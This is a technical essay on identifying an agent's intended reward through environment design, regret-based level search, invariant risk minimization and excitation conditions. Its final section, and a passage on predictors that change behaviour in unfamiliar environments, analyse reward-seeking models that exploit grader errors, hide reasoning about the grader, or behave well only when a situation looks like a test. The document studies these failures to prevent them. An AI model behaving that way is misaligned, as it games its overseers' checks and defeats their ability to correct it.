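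In a world with 1,024 states, ten environments are enough to find the state with the highest reward, and ten more are enough to find the one with the lowest. Another ten are enough to measure the rewards of all the other states to within about a thousandth of the gap between the highest and lowest, although the units and zero point of the reward remain unknown. In general, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The amount of data is still not small, because each environment reveals a choice in every state.

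Because real experimenters can't send an agent wherever they like, Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who has to choose from a fixed set of environments. Their greedy method keeps track of all the rewards that fit the behaviour seen so far and picks the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of them, whatever the agent does there. An environment never eliminates more candidates later than it would have earlier, and these diminishing returns make the greedy method nearly optimal. If some strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy method comes within ε of that reduction using at most n·ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the initial volume. When V/ε is 1,000, this limit is about 7n.

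One experiment tested a version of this method on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's largest error in the estimated rewards was 0.27 on average. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97, which is large enough to mistake a square worth 1 for a worthless one. The greedy method had reached that error after 16 mazes. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts had an error above 5.

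Some uncertainty about the reward may have no effect on how anyone should act, so reducing the volume of possible rewards isn't always the best use of a demonstration. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) presents a method for choosing environments by how much the uncertainty could hurt performance. The method starts with a probability for each candidate reward. In each available environment, it finds the policy that does best on average given those probabilities, and calculates how far this policy is expected to fall short of the best policy for the true reward. A person then demonstrates the task in the environment with the largest expected shortfall.

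For example, suppose the agent's objective is equally likely to be the coin or the right-hand end, and reaching the true objective is worth 10. In an original CoinRun level, running right is best under either objective, so the expected shortfall is zero and a demonstration there would not help identify the objective. In a level where the agent can reach only one of the two, any choice has an expected shortfall of 5, so the method picks that level. It also avoids levels that nobody can solve, because no policy falls short of the best result there. If the largest shortfall is zero, the average of the candidate rewards already leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment.

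One test used a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava, and the method could move the obstacles between them. After three mazes with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Demonstrations in random mazes also failed to reveal some goals, and some of those mazes had no solution.

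Results on harder tasks were mixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues used each method to learn from 50 demonstrations, then tested it in ten new environments with different walls, gravity or body shapes. In the table, 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is a random policy's.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
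| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

The last three tasks involve simulated bodies that hop, run or swim. On every task, learning a reward from several environments worked better than learning it from one, though randomly chosen environments helped very little in the maze. Choosing the environments carefully worked better than choosing them at random in the maze and on Swimmer, but no better on the hopping and running tasks. On Swimmer, copying the expert worked best, since the expert's movements worked well even when the body or gravity changed.

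### Teaching a reward that the teacher already knows

A teacher who knows the reward can choose lessons in advance. Larian and colleagues study such a teacher, who gives a learner feedback in several environments. Each demonstration, correction or comparison adds inequalities that the feature weights must satisfy.

The method first lists every distinct inequality that the available feedback could provide in any training environment. It then selects environments one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most new inequalities, until the selected environments can provide the whole list. Finally, it selects individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. In the coin example, the teacher would skip any level that only repeats inequalities already covered.

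Larian and colleagues tested this on two kinds of grid with 50 layouts each, 10 of which they held back. On the simpler grids, rewards taught this way produced optimal behaviour in all the held-back layouts, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used. On grids with lava, it was nearly optimal. A teacher that chose the same amount of feedback at random did worse throughout and covered only a small part of the list of inequalities.

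The random teacher failed because of which environments and lessons it chose, even though it used more environments than the selective teacher. With demonstrations on the lava grids, it used 7.1 environments on average, while the selective teacher used 5.5. With emergency stops, where the teacher only halts the agent before it does something bad, the figures were 15 and 12.

These results show how little feedback can be enough when it is well chosen, but they are an optimistic guide to practice. The teacher knows the exact weights and never makes a mistake, and its choices are compared with random ones rather than with those of a sensible human teacher. Like the other methods so far, this one infers a reward and doesn't control which objective a network acquires in training.

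### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Regret-based training addresses that problem. An agent's *regret* in a given level is the best expected result that any policy could achieve, minus the agent's own expected result. An agent that goes to the usual corner instead of seeking the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in that corner, but high regret when it is somewhere else. A program that searches for levels with high regret will therefore tend to find distinguishing cases, even if nobody has thought of the proxy.

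Abdel Sadek and colleagues express this as a contest in which an adversary picks the mixture of levels on which the agent has the most regret, and the agent is trained to keep this worst-case regret as small as possible. By their Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average result in deployment is within ε of the best possible on the intended objective.

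The proof is short. The adversary could have picked the deployment mixture of levels, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in could act optimally in all of them. The regret in deployment is therefore at most ε.

In the earlier example with a tolerance of 0.02, ordinary training could produce a policy that loses more than 0.9 in deployment. Under Theorem 2, the same tolerance limits the loss to 0.02. But the tolerance now applies to the worst mixture instead of the average level. This is much harder to achieve, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for doing so. The guarantee also covers only levels the adversary could have chosen. If the agent can't see everything that matters about a level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee becomes weaker.

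The adversary needs to look for high regret and not just low scores. A level where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese produces a low score but no regret, because even the best policy fails on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that picked the levels where the agent scored worst. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixtures, about 80 per cent of the levels it collected were impossible in this way, compared with about 18 per cent of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents learned almost nothing from the impossible levels and did badly everywhere.

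### How the search for levels works

The researchers compared two existing algorithms. The first is a version of *prioritized level replay* (PLR), which keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two steps. In one, it runs the agent on new levels from the ordinary generator without training it, and stores the levels with the highest estimated regret. In the other, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates. As the agent masters a level, the regret for that level falls and other levels replace it.

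PLR can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced. The second algorithm, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the levels it has just used for training, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the new versions with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese into or out of the corner. But if ACCEL found one maze with the cheese outside the corner, it could make many variations of it.

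Both algorithms need an estimate of the best possible result in each level. The researchers could calculate this result exactly in small mazes, but that isn't possible in most real tasks. They therefore also tested using the agent's highest score so far in each level as the estimate.

In Cheese in the Corner, where ordinary training needed about 10 per cent distinguishing levels, both algorithms succeeded at 1 per cent with either estimate of regret. ACCEL with exact regret did best, and was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 per cent. At that share, its generator would have produced only about 15 distinguishing levels in all of training in the cheese games. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the four combinations, and its performance fell as distinguishing levels became rarer.

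Regret-based training also depended less on how easily the agent could see the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the extra dish grids that undermined ordinary training had little effect on regret-based training, presumably because the algorithm could still detect the agent's regret.

The search takes more computing because the algorithms also have to run the agent on levels it doesn't train on. In the cheese games, a training run took about 80 minutes instead of 40. That extra time is modest if the alternative is to produce ten times as many distinguishing cases by hand.

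### Where the search fails

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score on them by chance. Its best score so far may be little better than its usual one, so the estimated regret could be low even when the true regret is high. ACCEL succeeded with exact regret, which suggests that the estimates caused the poor result.

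The problem extends beyond this game. Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a particular maze. Its best score so far and its current score are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero and provides no basis for selecting that maze. The estimate works only if the agent sometimes does the right thing by accident. The same obstacle kept the language models in the puzzle study from learning to switch tools. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second agent to estimate the best possible score, but that agent could follow the same proxy if it were trained in the same way.

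Biased estimates harmed ACCEL more than PLR here because ACCEL can multiply levels, and the bias leads it to multiply the wrong ones.

Neither algorithm can help if neither the generator nor the edits can produce a distinguishing level. When the generator always put the cheese in the corner and the edits couldn't move it, the agents pursued the corner. Once edits could move the cheese to a random position, ACCEL prevented this failure with both exact and estimated regret, even though the generator still produced no distinguishing levels.

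Regret-based training therefore requires designers to build a generator or editor that can vary whatever the proxy depends on, but they don't have to identify the proxy or recognise the distinguishing cases. For the original CoinRun levels, someone would have had to make the coin's position adjustable. That is much easier than predicting what the agent will pursue, at least in a game with few movable objects. It is less clear how to write such an editor for conversations with a language model.

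### The reward has to be right in unusual cases

A search for high-regret levels also finds levels where the reward function is wrong. If the grader rewards the wrong behavior in a few unusual levels, an agent with the intended objective will score badly there. The algorithm cannot distinguish this from a failure to pursue the intended objective, so it will train the agent on those levels until the agent does what the grader rewards.

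Suppose that in every level the agent can reach either the coin or the right-hand end, but not both. The grader rewards the coin in 95 per cent of levels and mistakenly rewards the right-hand end in the other 5 per cent. The agent can't tell which levels have the wrong reward, so ordinary training favours always taking the coin, which earns the reward 95 per cent of the time.

If the agent takes the coin with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the correctly graded levels and p in the wrongly graded ones. Its worst-case regret is smallest at p = ½, so an agent trained to minimise this takes the coin only half the time. The same holds if the grader is wrong in only one level per million, provided the search can find those levels, because worst-case regret doesn't depend on how rare the mistakes are. If the agent could recognise the wrongly graded levels, it would learn to pursue the right-hand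 end in exactly those.

Designers can reduce this risk by checking the rewards in the levels that the search selects, which are far fewer than the levels it examines. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by He and Dragan that uses search mainly for this purpose. A person writes a first version of the reward function, and a program looks for unusual environments where that function may give bad results. The person then corrects the function before anyone relies on it. This works as long as the person can tell what the right behaviour is in those environments.

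## Why identification gets harder with many features

A designer can separate two known features with a few well-chosen levels, but real training situations differ in far more ways. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the data must vary in d directions, so 20 episodes with exact rewards can be enough for 20 features. This is so few only because each feature's weight in the sum stays the same whatever other features are present.

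A neural network has no such restriction. It could learn an objective that rewards the coin except when an enemy is near and the level is dark. Twenty features that can each be present or absent form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a model that can score each combination separately has that many unknowns.

| What the reward may depend on | Unknowns with 20 features |
|---|---|
| Each feature separately, plus a constant | 21 |
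| Also pairs of features | 211 |
| Also groups of three | 1,351 |
| Any combination | 1,048,576 |

If a case makes up a share p of the training distribution, it takes about 3/p independent samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Suppose five conditions each hold in a tenth of levels, independently of one another. All five then hold in one level in 100,000, so it takes about 300,000 levels to have that chance of seeing them together. The maze experiments showed that agents may need to see such cases thousands of times.

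Covering small combinations of features takes far fewer levels. If each of the 20 features is present in half of all levels, independently of the others, 91 random levels have at least a 95 per cent chance of including every setting of every three features. So if a proxy fails whenever the coin is away from the wall, an enemy is near and the level is dark, one of those levels will probably reveal it. But 91 rewards cannot determine 1,351 unknowns, so covering these combinations is not enough to identify the objective.

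### Comparing environments instead of covering cases

A network trained to tell cows from camels may instead learn to tell grass from sand, because most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that differences between photographs from different countries can help separate the animal from its background. Perhaps 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another, while a cow's shape is the same in both. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together, which loses this information.

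In invariant risk minimization (IRM), the learner computes some quantities from each input and predicts from them. It may use only quantities for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. Among the options that meet this condition, it picks the one with the lowest total error.

In one of the paper's examples, X1 causes an outcome Y, which in turn causes X2. Y is X1 plus noise, and X2 is Y plus noise with a variance of 1. X1 and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

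| Inputs used to predict Y | Best weights at variance 10 | Best weights at variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Ordinary training uses both inputs and relies mostly on X2, because that gives the smallest errors. The best weights differ between the environments, so IRM rules out this solution and uses X1 alone. Its predictions still work if someone later sets X2 to a million.

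IRM cannot correct an error that all the environments share. If a grader overrates the right-hand end by 0.3 in every environment, the weights (1, 0.3) are best in all of them, so they pass the test.

### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments a linear version of IRM needs. The learner predicts a label of +1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Another d_e features are misleading because their relation to the label changes between environments. In environment e, their averages are μ_e when the label is +1 and −μ_e when it is −1. To keep the algebra short, let each feature have a variance of 1 around its average.

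The learner can combine the misleading features using a list of weights p. For examples labelled +1, this combination has the average p·μ_e, meaning the sum of each weight times the matching average. The best way to predict from the combination depends on the environment only through this number. The combination therefore looks invariant if

p·μ₁ = p·μ₂ = … = p·μ_E = 1,

where E is the number of environments. (The choice of 1 only sets the scale of p.) Each environment adds one linear equation, and p has d_e unknown entries. If E is at most d_e and the lists of averages are linearly independent, a solution always exists. With d_e + 1 environments there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no solution.

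For example, take two misleading features.

| Environment | Average of feature 1 | Average of feature 2 | Feature 1 + 2 × feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With the first two environments, each feature fails the test on its own, but the combination in the last column passes. It fails when the third environment is added, and no other combination passes in all three. A third environment with averages of 2 and 1.5 would not have ruled out this combination, because its average would again be 5.

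Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the number of training environments (E) is at most the number of misleading features (d_e), a predictor that adds some combination of misleading features has a lower training error than one using only the reliable features. IRM therefore selects the predictor with the misleading features. With 1,000 misleading features, ruling this out requires at least 1,001 environments.

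Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee with a similar but stricter requirement. For 10 reliable and 90 misleading features, it requires about 100 environments, compared with 91 in the later result. But they called their theorem pessimistic, because two environments had often been enough in their experiments. In one test with ten misleading features and three environments, IRM estimated the weights far more accurately than ordinary training. They suggested that in many problems, no wrong solution can look invariant across even two different environments.

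Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove a version of this for problems with a finite number of possible inputs. If the environments also vary so regularly that their behaviour over any small range of settings determines it everywhere, almost any two of them are enough to find every truly invariant solution. This is compatible with the larger number above because a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a wrong grouping would match in both environments only by coincidence. Continuous weights, however, can be adjusted until a combination matches. Neural networks have continuous weights, so the larger number is probably the better guide for them.

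The regularity is also essential. Kamath and colleagues show that if the environments vary continuously but have no further regularity, even infinitely many training environments can be too few, because the pattern may change just outside the range they cover.

### When the test itself is too weak

The exact IRM test is hard to compute, so the practical algorithm instead checks that multiplying all the predictions in each environment by a constant would not reduce the error there. Kamath and colleagues found a simple problem in which this easier test leads to worse results than ordinary training.

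The task is to predict a label of +1 or −1 from an object's shape and colour. Shape points to the wrong label 10 per cent of the time in every environment. Colour is wrong 20 per cent of the time in one training environment and 25 per cent in the other. The predictor outputs a when both shape and colour point to +1, and b when shape points to +1 but colour points to −1. When shape points to −1, the outputs are −a if colour agrees and −b if it doesn't. A predictor that ignores colour has a = b, and the best value for both is 0.8.

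The easier test gives one equation per environment. This equation is linear in colour's error rate, so a predictor that passes at two different rates passes at all of them. The algebra leaves two possibilities: a = b, or a + b = 1.25. The second allows predictors that use colour. Of these, the algorithm selects a = 0.96 and b = 0.29 because this pair has the lowest training error. Ordinary training gives a = 0.94 and b = 0.45, a predictor that relies less on colour. The table shows the resulting errors.

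| Method | Colour wrong 20% of the time | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM makes the same choice no matter how many environments are added, as long as colour is wrong less than 28 per cent of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images of coloured digits with these error rates, practical IRM did about as badly as ordinary training. It did much better than ordinary training on the original version of that task, where colour was a more reliable clue than shape during training.

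### Non-linear predictors and unfamiliar environments

Once the predictor can be non-linear, having enough training environments no longer guarantees identification. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by drawing a large ball around the typical misleading features of each training environment and constructing a predictor that, within these balls, uses only the reliable features. Outside them, it also uses the misleading features, as an ordinarily trained predictor would.

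With one choice of radius, at most a fraction e^(−d_e/8) of the training data falls outside the balls. For 100 misleading features, that is at most about four examples in a million, so a good chance of seeing even one requires about 800,000 examples. For 200 features, it requires more than 200 billion. But in an environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the misleading features are also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is almost always wrong.

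The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A network would have to learn to recognise unfamiliar environments and change its behaviour in them, with almost no reward for doing so. However, the policy "behave well when this looks like a test" has the same form, and there are other reasons a language model would learn what tests look like.

### Directions that barely vary

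A rank condition can hold while the data say almost nothing about some direction. This becomes more likely as features are added, even if they are independent of one another. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes with noisy rewards (σ = 1), and each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard result about random matrices gives these approximate values:

| Number of features | Excitation level in the sample | Standard deviation in the least certain direction |
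|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 0.003 | 0.62 |

The rank is full in every row, but with 900 features a difference of 1 between two objectives could easily be noise.

Errors in the data can also make a rank test pass when it should fail. In the world with two rooms and two buttons, both buttons swap rooms, so an observer can't tell how good one room is compared with the other. If each button works only 90 per cent of the time, the observer might estimate 91 per cent for the red one and 89 per cent for the blue one. The estimated next-state tables then differ, so the rank rises from 0 to 1 and the reward seems identifiable. But to find the relative value of the rooms, the observer would have to divide by the difference of 0.02, which is pure sampling error, and this would make any mistake in the recorded choices 50 times as large.

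Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for this problem. They measure how strongly the estimated matrix constrains its second-weakest direction, since the weakest corresponds to the harmless added constant. Call this strength s. If the estimated next-state tables are within ε of the true ones, the reward is identifiable whenever

s > ε·√(2|A|)·γ,

where |A| is the number of actions and γ the larger discount factor. With two actions and γ = 0.9, s must exceed 1.8ε. The buttons can never pass this test, because s then comes entirely from the errors. The price is more data. The error ε shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an s that is ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many samples to confirm.

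Sampling error can cause the opposite problem in IRM. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the easier test finds the right predictor, and changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point. After that, the only predictor that passed in all three was the one that always outputs zero. The practical algorithm avoids this by penalising violations instead of forbidding them, but nobody has a principled way to choose the size of the penalty.

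### Can better experiments rescue a sloppy model?

Biologists have argued for years about directions that barely vary. Their main example is a model of how cells respond to two growth factors. Researchers originally fitted its 48 unknown parameters to fewer than 70 measurements, which left the parameters uncertain by factors of 50 to a million. Models like this are called *sloppy* because the eigenvalues of their information matrix are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, with no clear gap between the parameters that matter and those that don't. An earlier study of 17 such models concluded that most of their parameters would be difficult or impossible to estimate, even with unrealistically good data.

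Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) disagreed in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*. They simulated 164,500 possible experiments on the growth-factor model, varying the doses and making up to three proteins much more or less abundant. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10 per cent. They then added experiments one at a time, each time choosing the one that determined the most new directions. Five experiments were enough to determine all 48 parameters. Twenty chosen at random were not enough, and neither were the 20 most informative individually, because many of those gave the same information.

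In *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied that part of the improvement came from having much more data. According to lecture slides by Transtrum (2017), the five experiments measured every chemical species at 100 time points, giving about 200 times as many measurements as the original data, with half the assumed error. Even then, the eigenvalues spanned five orders of magnitude. In *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) maintained that the parameters are "in principle knowable" and that well-chosen experiments make learning them much faster.

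The amount of data explains part of the difference in uncertainty, but not all of it. If all measurements were equally informative, cutting their number by a factor of 200 and doubling their errors would make the uncertainty about 28 times as large, raising it from 10 to 280 per cent. That is a large increase, but far less than a factor of a million. The 20 random experiments also did worse than the five chosen ones, despite containing four times as much data.

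*Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) shows that sloppiness need not prevent identification in principle. All the models it examined were sloppy, yet perfect data would have identified their parameters.

Apgar and colleagues chose their experiments using the true parameter values, which a real experimenter doesn't know. In *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design* (2013), Hagen, White and Tidor instead used the values fitted so far, and a handful of simulated experiments still constrained the model well.

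### When choosing the inputs helps little

Designing experiments takes effort, and random inputs are sometimes nearly as good as designed ones. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, study when this happens. In their setting, an engineer knows that the true system is one of a finite list of linear systems and can use only limited input power.

For each false candidate, a matrix records how far its predictions differ from the true system's under each pattern of inputs. Random inputs spread their power evenly over all patterns, so the information they provide depends on the matrix's average eigenvalue. The best input puts all its power into the pattern that most clearly separates the candidate from the true system, so the information it provides depends on the largest eigenvalue. With a single false candidate and little noise in the system, the best input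 reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly the largest eigenvalue divided by the average.

Suppose a system has 100 input channels, and the two candidates differ only in their response to the first. Random inputs put only 1 per cent of their power into that channel, so an input designed to use it alone needs about a hundredth of the data. If the candidates differ equally in all directions, the eigenvalues are equal and no designed input needs less data than random inputs. With several false candidates, the same input has to distinguish the true system from all of them.

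Simulations were consistent with this. When four candidates differed in only a few specific entries, designed inputs identified the true system much faster than random ones. When the researchers instead used 20 alternatives generated at random around the true system, the advantage was much smaller. Their algorithm designs each input as if its current guess of the true system were correct. In these simulations, it did about as well as a version that was given the true system and also designed its inputs step by step.

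In game levels, unlike in these systems, designers can move the coin at random without limiting how much they can vary the enemies, so randomising everything may take very little extra effort. Deliberate design helps most when a distinguishing case requires several conditions at once. A designer who knows the five conditions can build the case that occurs in only one random level in 100,000.

### Assumptions that make the problem smaller

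A short list of candidates reduces the amount of data needed, because the inputs have to excite only the directions in which the candidates differ. This is a weaker condition than persistent excitation. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues show that with N false candidates and a permitted error probability δ, the amount of data needed grows only with log(N/δ). At δ = 0.05, ruling out a million false candidates takes less than three times as much data as ruling out 20, if the closest candidate is equally easy to rule out in both cases.

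But a flexible model class contains an enormous number of candidate objectives. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to label every combination of 20 binary features as good or bad. The natural logarithm of that number is about 727,000, so the formula barely improves on counting the cases.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends on at most three of the 20 features, in any way, without knowing which three. Any two such rewards involve at most six features, so they can be told apart by seeing every setting of those six. About 1,130 random levels, roughly a thousandth of the number of cases, have at least a 95 per cent chance of including every setting of every group of six features. If they do, and the rewards are exact, they are enough to identify the right reward. But if the true reward also depends on a fourth feature in some rare situation, the method may return a wrong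 reward that fits all the data.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use similar assumptions for an agent whose reward changes over time. Behaviour then leaves one number undetermined for every state at every step, so there are far too many possible explanations. Their first method works backwards from the final step for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then records a change and starts again from there. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in a reasonable amount of time. Their second method looks for rewards made from as few underlying features as possible, which don't have to be specified in advance.

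These methods find the simplest explanation, which is the true one only if the agent's reward is that simple. Two explanations can also be equally simple, such as "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end".

Designers also don't need to identify a network's weights, only the function it computes. In a layer with 100 hidden units, there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways to rearrange the units and their connections without changing the output. Even parameters with a physical meaning may not need to be known. The growth-factor model correctly predicted the results of new experiments even though its parameters were hugely uncertain.

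### Persistent excitation for neural networks

A useful definition of persistent excitation for neural networks would let designers check, before or during training, whether their data are varied enough. Each existing definition covers part of the problem.

The easiest case is a system whose output is a weighted sum of known non-linear features. In *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the usual condition to those features instead of the raw inputs. They prove that random inputs provide enough excitation in stable systems if the features are *analytic* functions, such as polynomials, sines and cosines. An analytic function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere, so random variation around any state gives some information about every weight.

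Many networks use units that break this condition, such as ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose a ReLU unit responds only when x is above 5, but x stays between −1 and 1 during training. The data then contain no information about the unit's output weight, however random the inputs are within that range. Musavi and colleagues cite an earlier counterexample of this kind to explain why random inputs can fail.

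Replacing the unit with a smooth version satisfies the theorem but hardly helps in practice. One common smooth version, log(1 + e^(10(x−5)))/10, is less than a billionth of a billionth at x = 1. The excitation level is then positive, but too small for any realistic amount of data to make use of it.

These results also take the features as given. The conditions of Nar and Sastry and of Shen and colleagues allow features to change during training, but they concern the weights or the network's stability. Testing whether the data determine every weight would almost always give a negative result because of the harmless rearrangements above. Designers need a guarantee that any two networks that do well in training will also make equally good decisions in deployment. The two-mode predictor shows that, for sufficiently flexible networks, only data that roughly cover the deployment situations can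 guarantee this.

The weaker condition for a finite list of candidates may be the most practical substitute. It compares the candidates' predictions, however they are represented, so designers can apply the same idea to objectives. For each pair of objectives, they can calculate how often and how strongly the two would reward different behaviour on the training data. If the difference is close to zero for some pair, they know which cases to add. This doesn't require examining the network's weights, but it covers only the objectives on the list.

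### Proxies that nobody has listed

The hardest proxies to rule out are those that nobody has thought of. Designers can't deliberately build a situation to expose such a proxy, and a rank test on the known features can't detect it. For example, suppose the original CoinRun levels have a torch beside the coin, and designers add levels with the coin in random places, using a level editor that always draws a torch beside it. The coin and the right-hand end now vary independently, so the excitation level for those two features can be as high as possible, but it is zero for the coin and the torch because they always appear together.

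Carefully chosen experiments can even make predictions worse when a model leaves out some of the chemistry. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) showed this for the growth-factor model in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*. They built a more detailed version with 70 parameters and treated it as reality. The simpler model had worked well on the original kind of data, where the missing details hardly mattered, but the five experiments that Apgar and colleagues had selected created conditions where they did. With data from those experiments, researchers could estimate the simple model's parameters accurately, but the model fitted badly and made worse predictions than before. White and colleagues found the same problem in models of DNA repair.

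Experiments separate the known candidates by creating unusual conditions, in which other influences can become important. The same could happen in training levels built to separate two objectives. A reward model based only on the coin and the right-hand end might fit ordinary levels perfectly but fail in levels with ledges and corridors, where something else affects the reward.

If a reward model's errors are larger than the noise can explain, it probably lacks a feature, and designers can look for what the worst cases have in common. This works only if the missing feature varies separately from the features the model already has. Leaving out the torch would cause no errors, because the torch accompanies the coin in every level.

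Random variation offers some protection because it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular proxy. The 91 random levels described earlier cover every group of three features that the generator varies, so it helps to look for features that it holds fixed or always changes together. It also helps to have different people build separate generators, since they are less likely to introduce the same accidental correlation.

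Designers can also use the 3/p rule in reverse to put an upper limit on how often an unknown proxy causes failures, without identifying the proxy. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen situations from deployment and find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that failures occur in fewer than one situation in 1,000. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day within that limit. The check also depends on someone recognising failures and on the system behaving the same way in situations that nobody checks.

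## When the competing objective is the reward signal itself

Some proxies are easy to name but cannot be exposed by new training situations. The main example is the recorded reward. Moving the coin away from the right-hand end makes "go right" earn less than "get the coin", but no position of the coin makes "do whatever earns the reward" earn less than any other objective.

The *grader* is the process that assigns the reward. It may be a person, a program that tests code, or another model that scores answers. *Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, regardless of what the designers intended.

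### A third feature that always fits

Let x3 be the recorded reward, so that the candidate objectives in the two-feature example become

r̂ = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3.

If the grader never makes a mistake, x3 equals x1 in every episode. For any q between 0 and 1, the data then require w2 = 0 and w1 + w3 = 1. Moving the coin rules out the right-hand end as the objective, but every point on the line from (1, 0, 0), the intended objective, to (0, 0, 1), the recorded reward, still fits the data. The excitation level is zero whatever q is.

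Suppose the grader records the wrong reward in a randomly chosen share h of episodes. Training fits the recorded reward, so (0, 0, 1) still has no error, while (1, 0, 0) has an average squared error of 4h. The two features now vary separately, and the data identify a single answer, (0, 0, 1), which is the wrong one. The grader's mistakes are distinguishing cases under the earlier definition, because pursuing the reward there gives a worse result by the intended objective, but training favours the proxy in these cases.

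This calculation is too favourable to reward-seeking, because an agent has to predict what the grader will do before it acts, and it may be wrong. Suppose the prediction differs from the recorded reward in a share b of episodes, independently of the grader's own errors. The best weights are then as follows.

| Grader wrong (h) | Prediction of the grader wrong (b) | Weight on the coin | Weight on the predicted reward |
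|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The data favour the intended objective when the grader is accurate and hard to predict. As a model becomes more capable, b should fall, but h stays the same unless someone improves the grader. In harder tasks, the agent may also misjudge what the designers wanted, which has the same effect as a larger h.

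### The argument and its premises

The case that varied tasks cannot remove reward-seeking rests on four premises:

1. Training changes the model only through the recorded rewards.
2. Where the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model earns as much as one with the intended objective.
3. Where the grader errs, the reward-seeking model earns more.
4. The model represents its grader in a way that can guide its behaviour.

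If the first three conditions hold, reward-seeking never earns less reward than the intended objective on new tasks. The fourth condition has to hold for reward-seeking to exist.

The premise about recorded rewards describes reinforcement learning alone. Language models also learn from pretraining and written examples, and the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues showed that such data can affect which objective a model adopts. Designers could also grade a model's written reasoning and penalise any mention of the grader. But the model would then adjust its reasoning to the grader too, and it can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

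A model that pursues reward must predict its grader correctly to get as much reward as a model that simply does the task. In *Physics of RL*, Alexander Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, writes that the two get equal reward only if the reward-seeking model is intelligent enough, the reward can be inferred, and long reasoning is not penalised. If it is penalised, the model that simply does the task has a small advantage.

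A reward-seeking model gains from the grader's errors only if it can predict them. It therefore benefits from systematic errors, such as always accepting code that passes the visible tests, but not from random ones.

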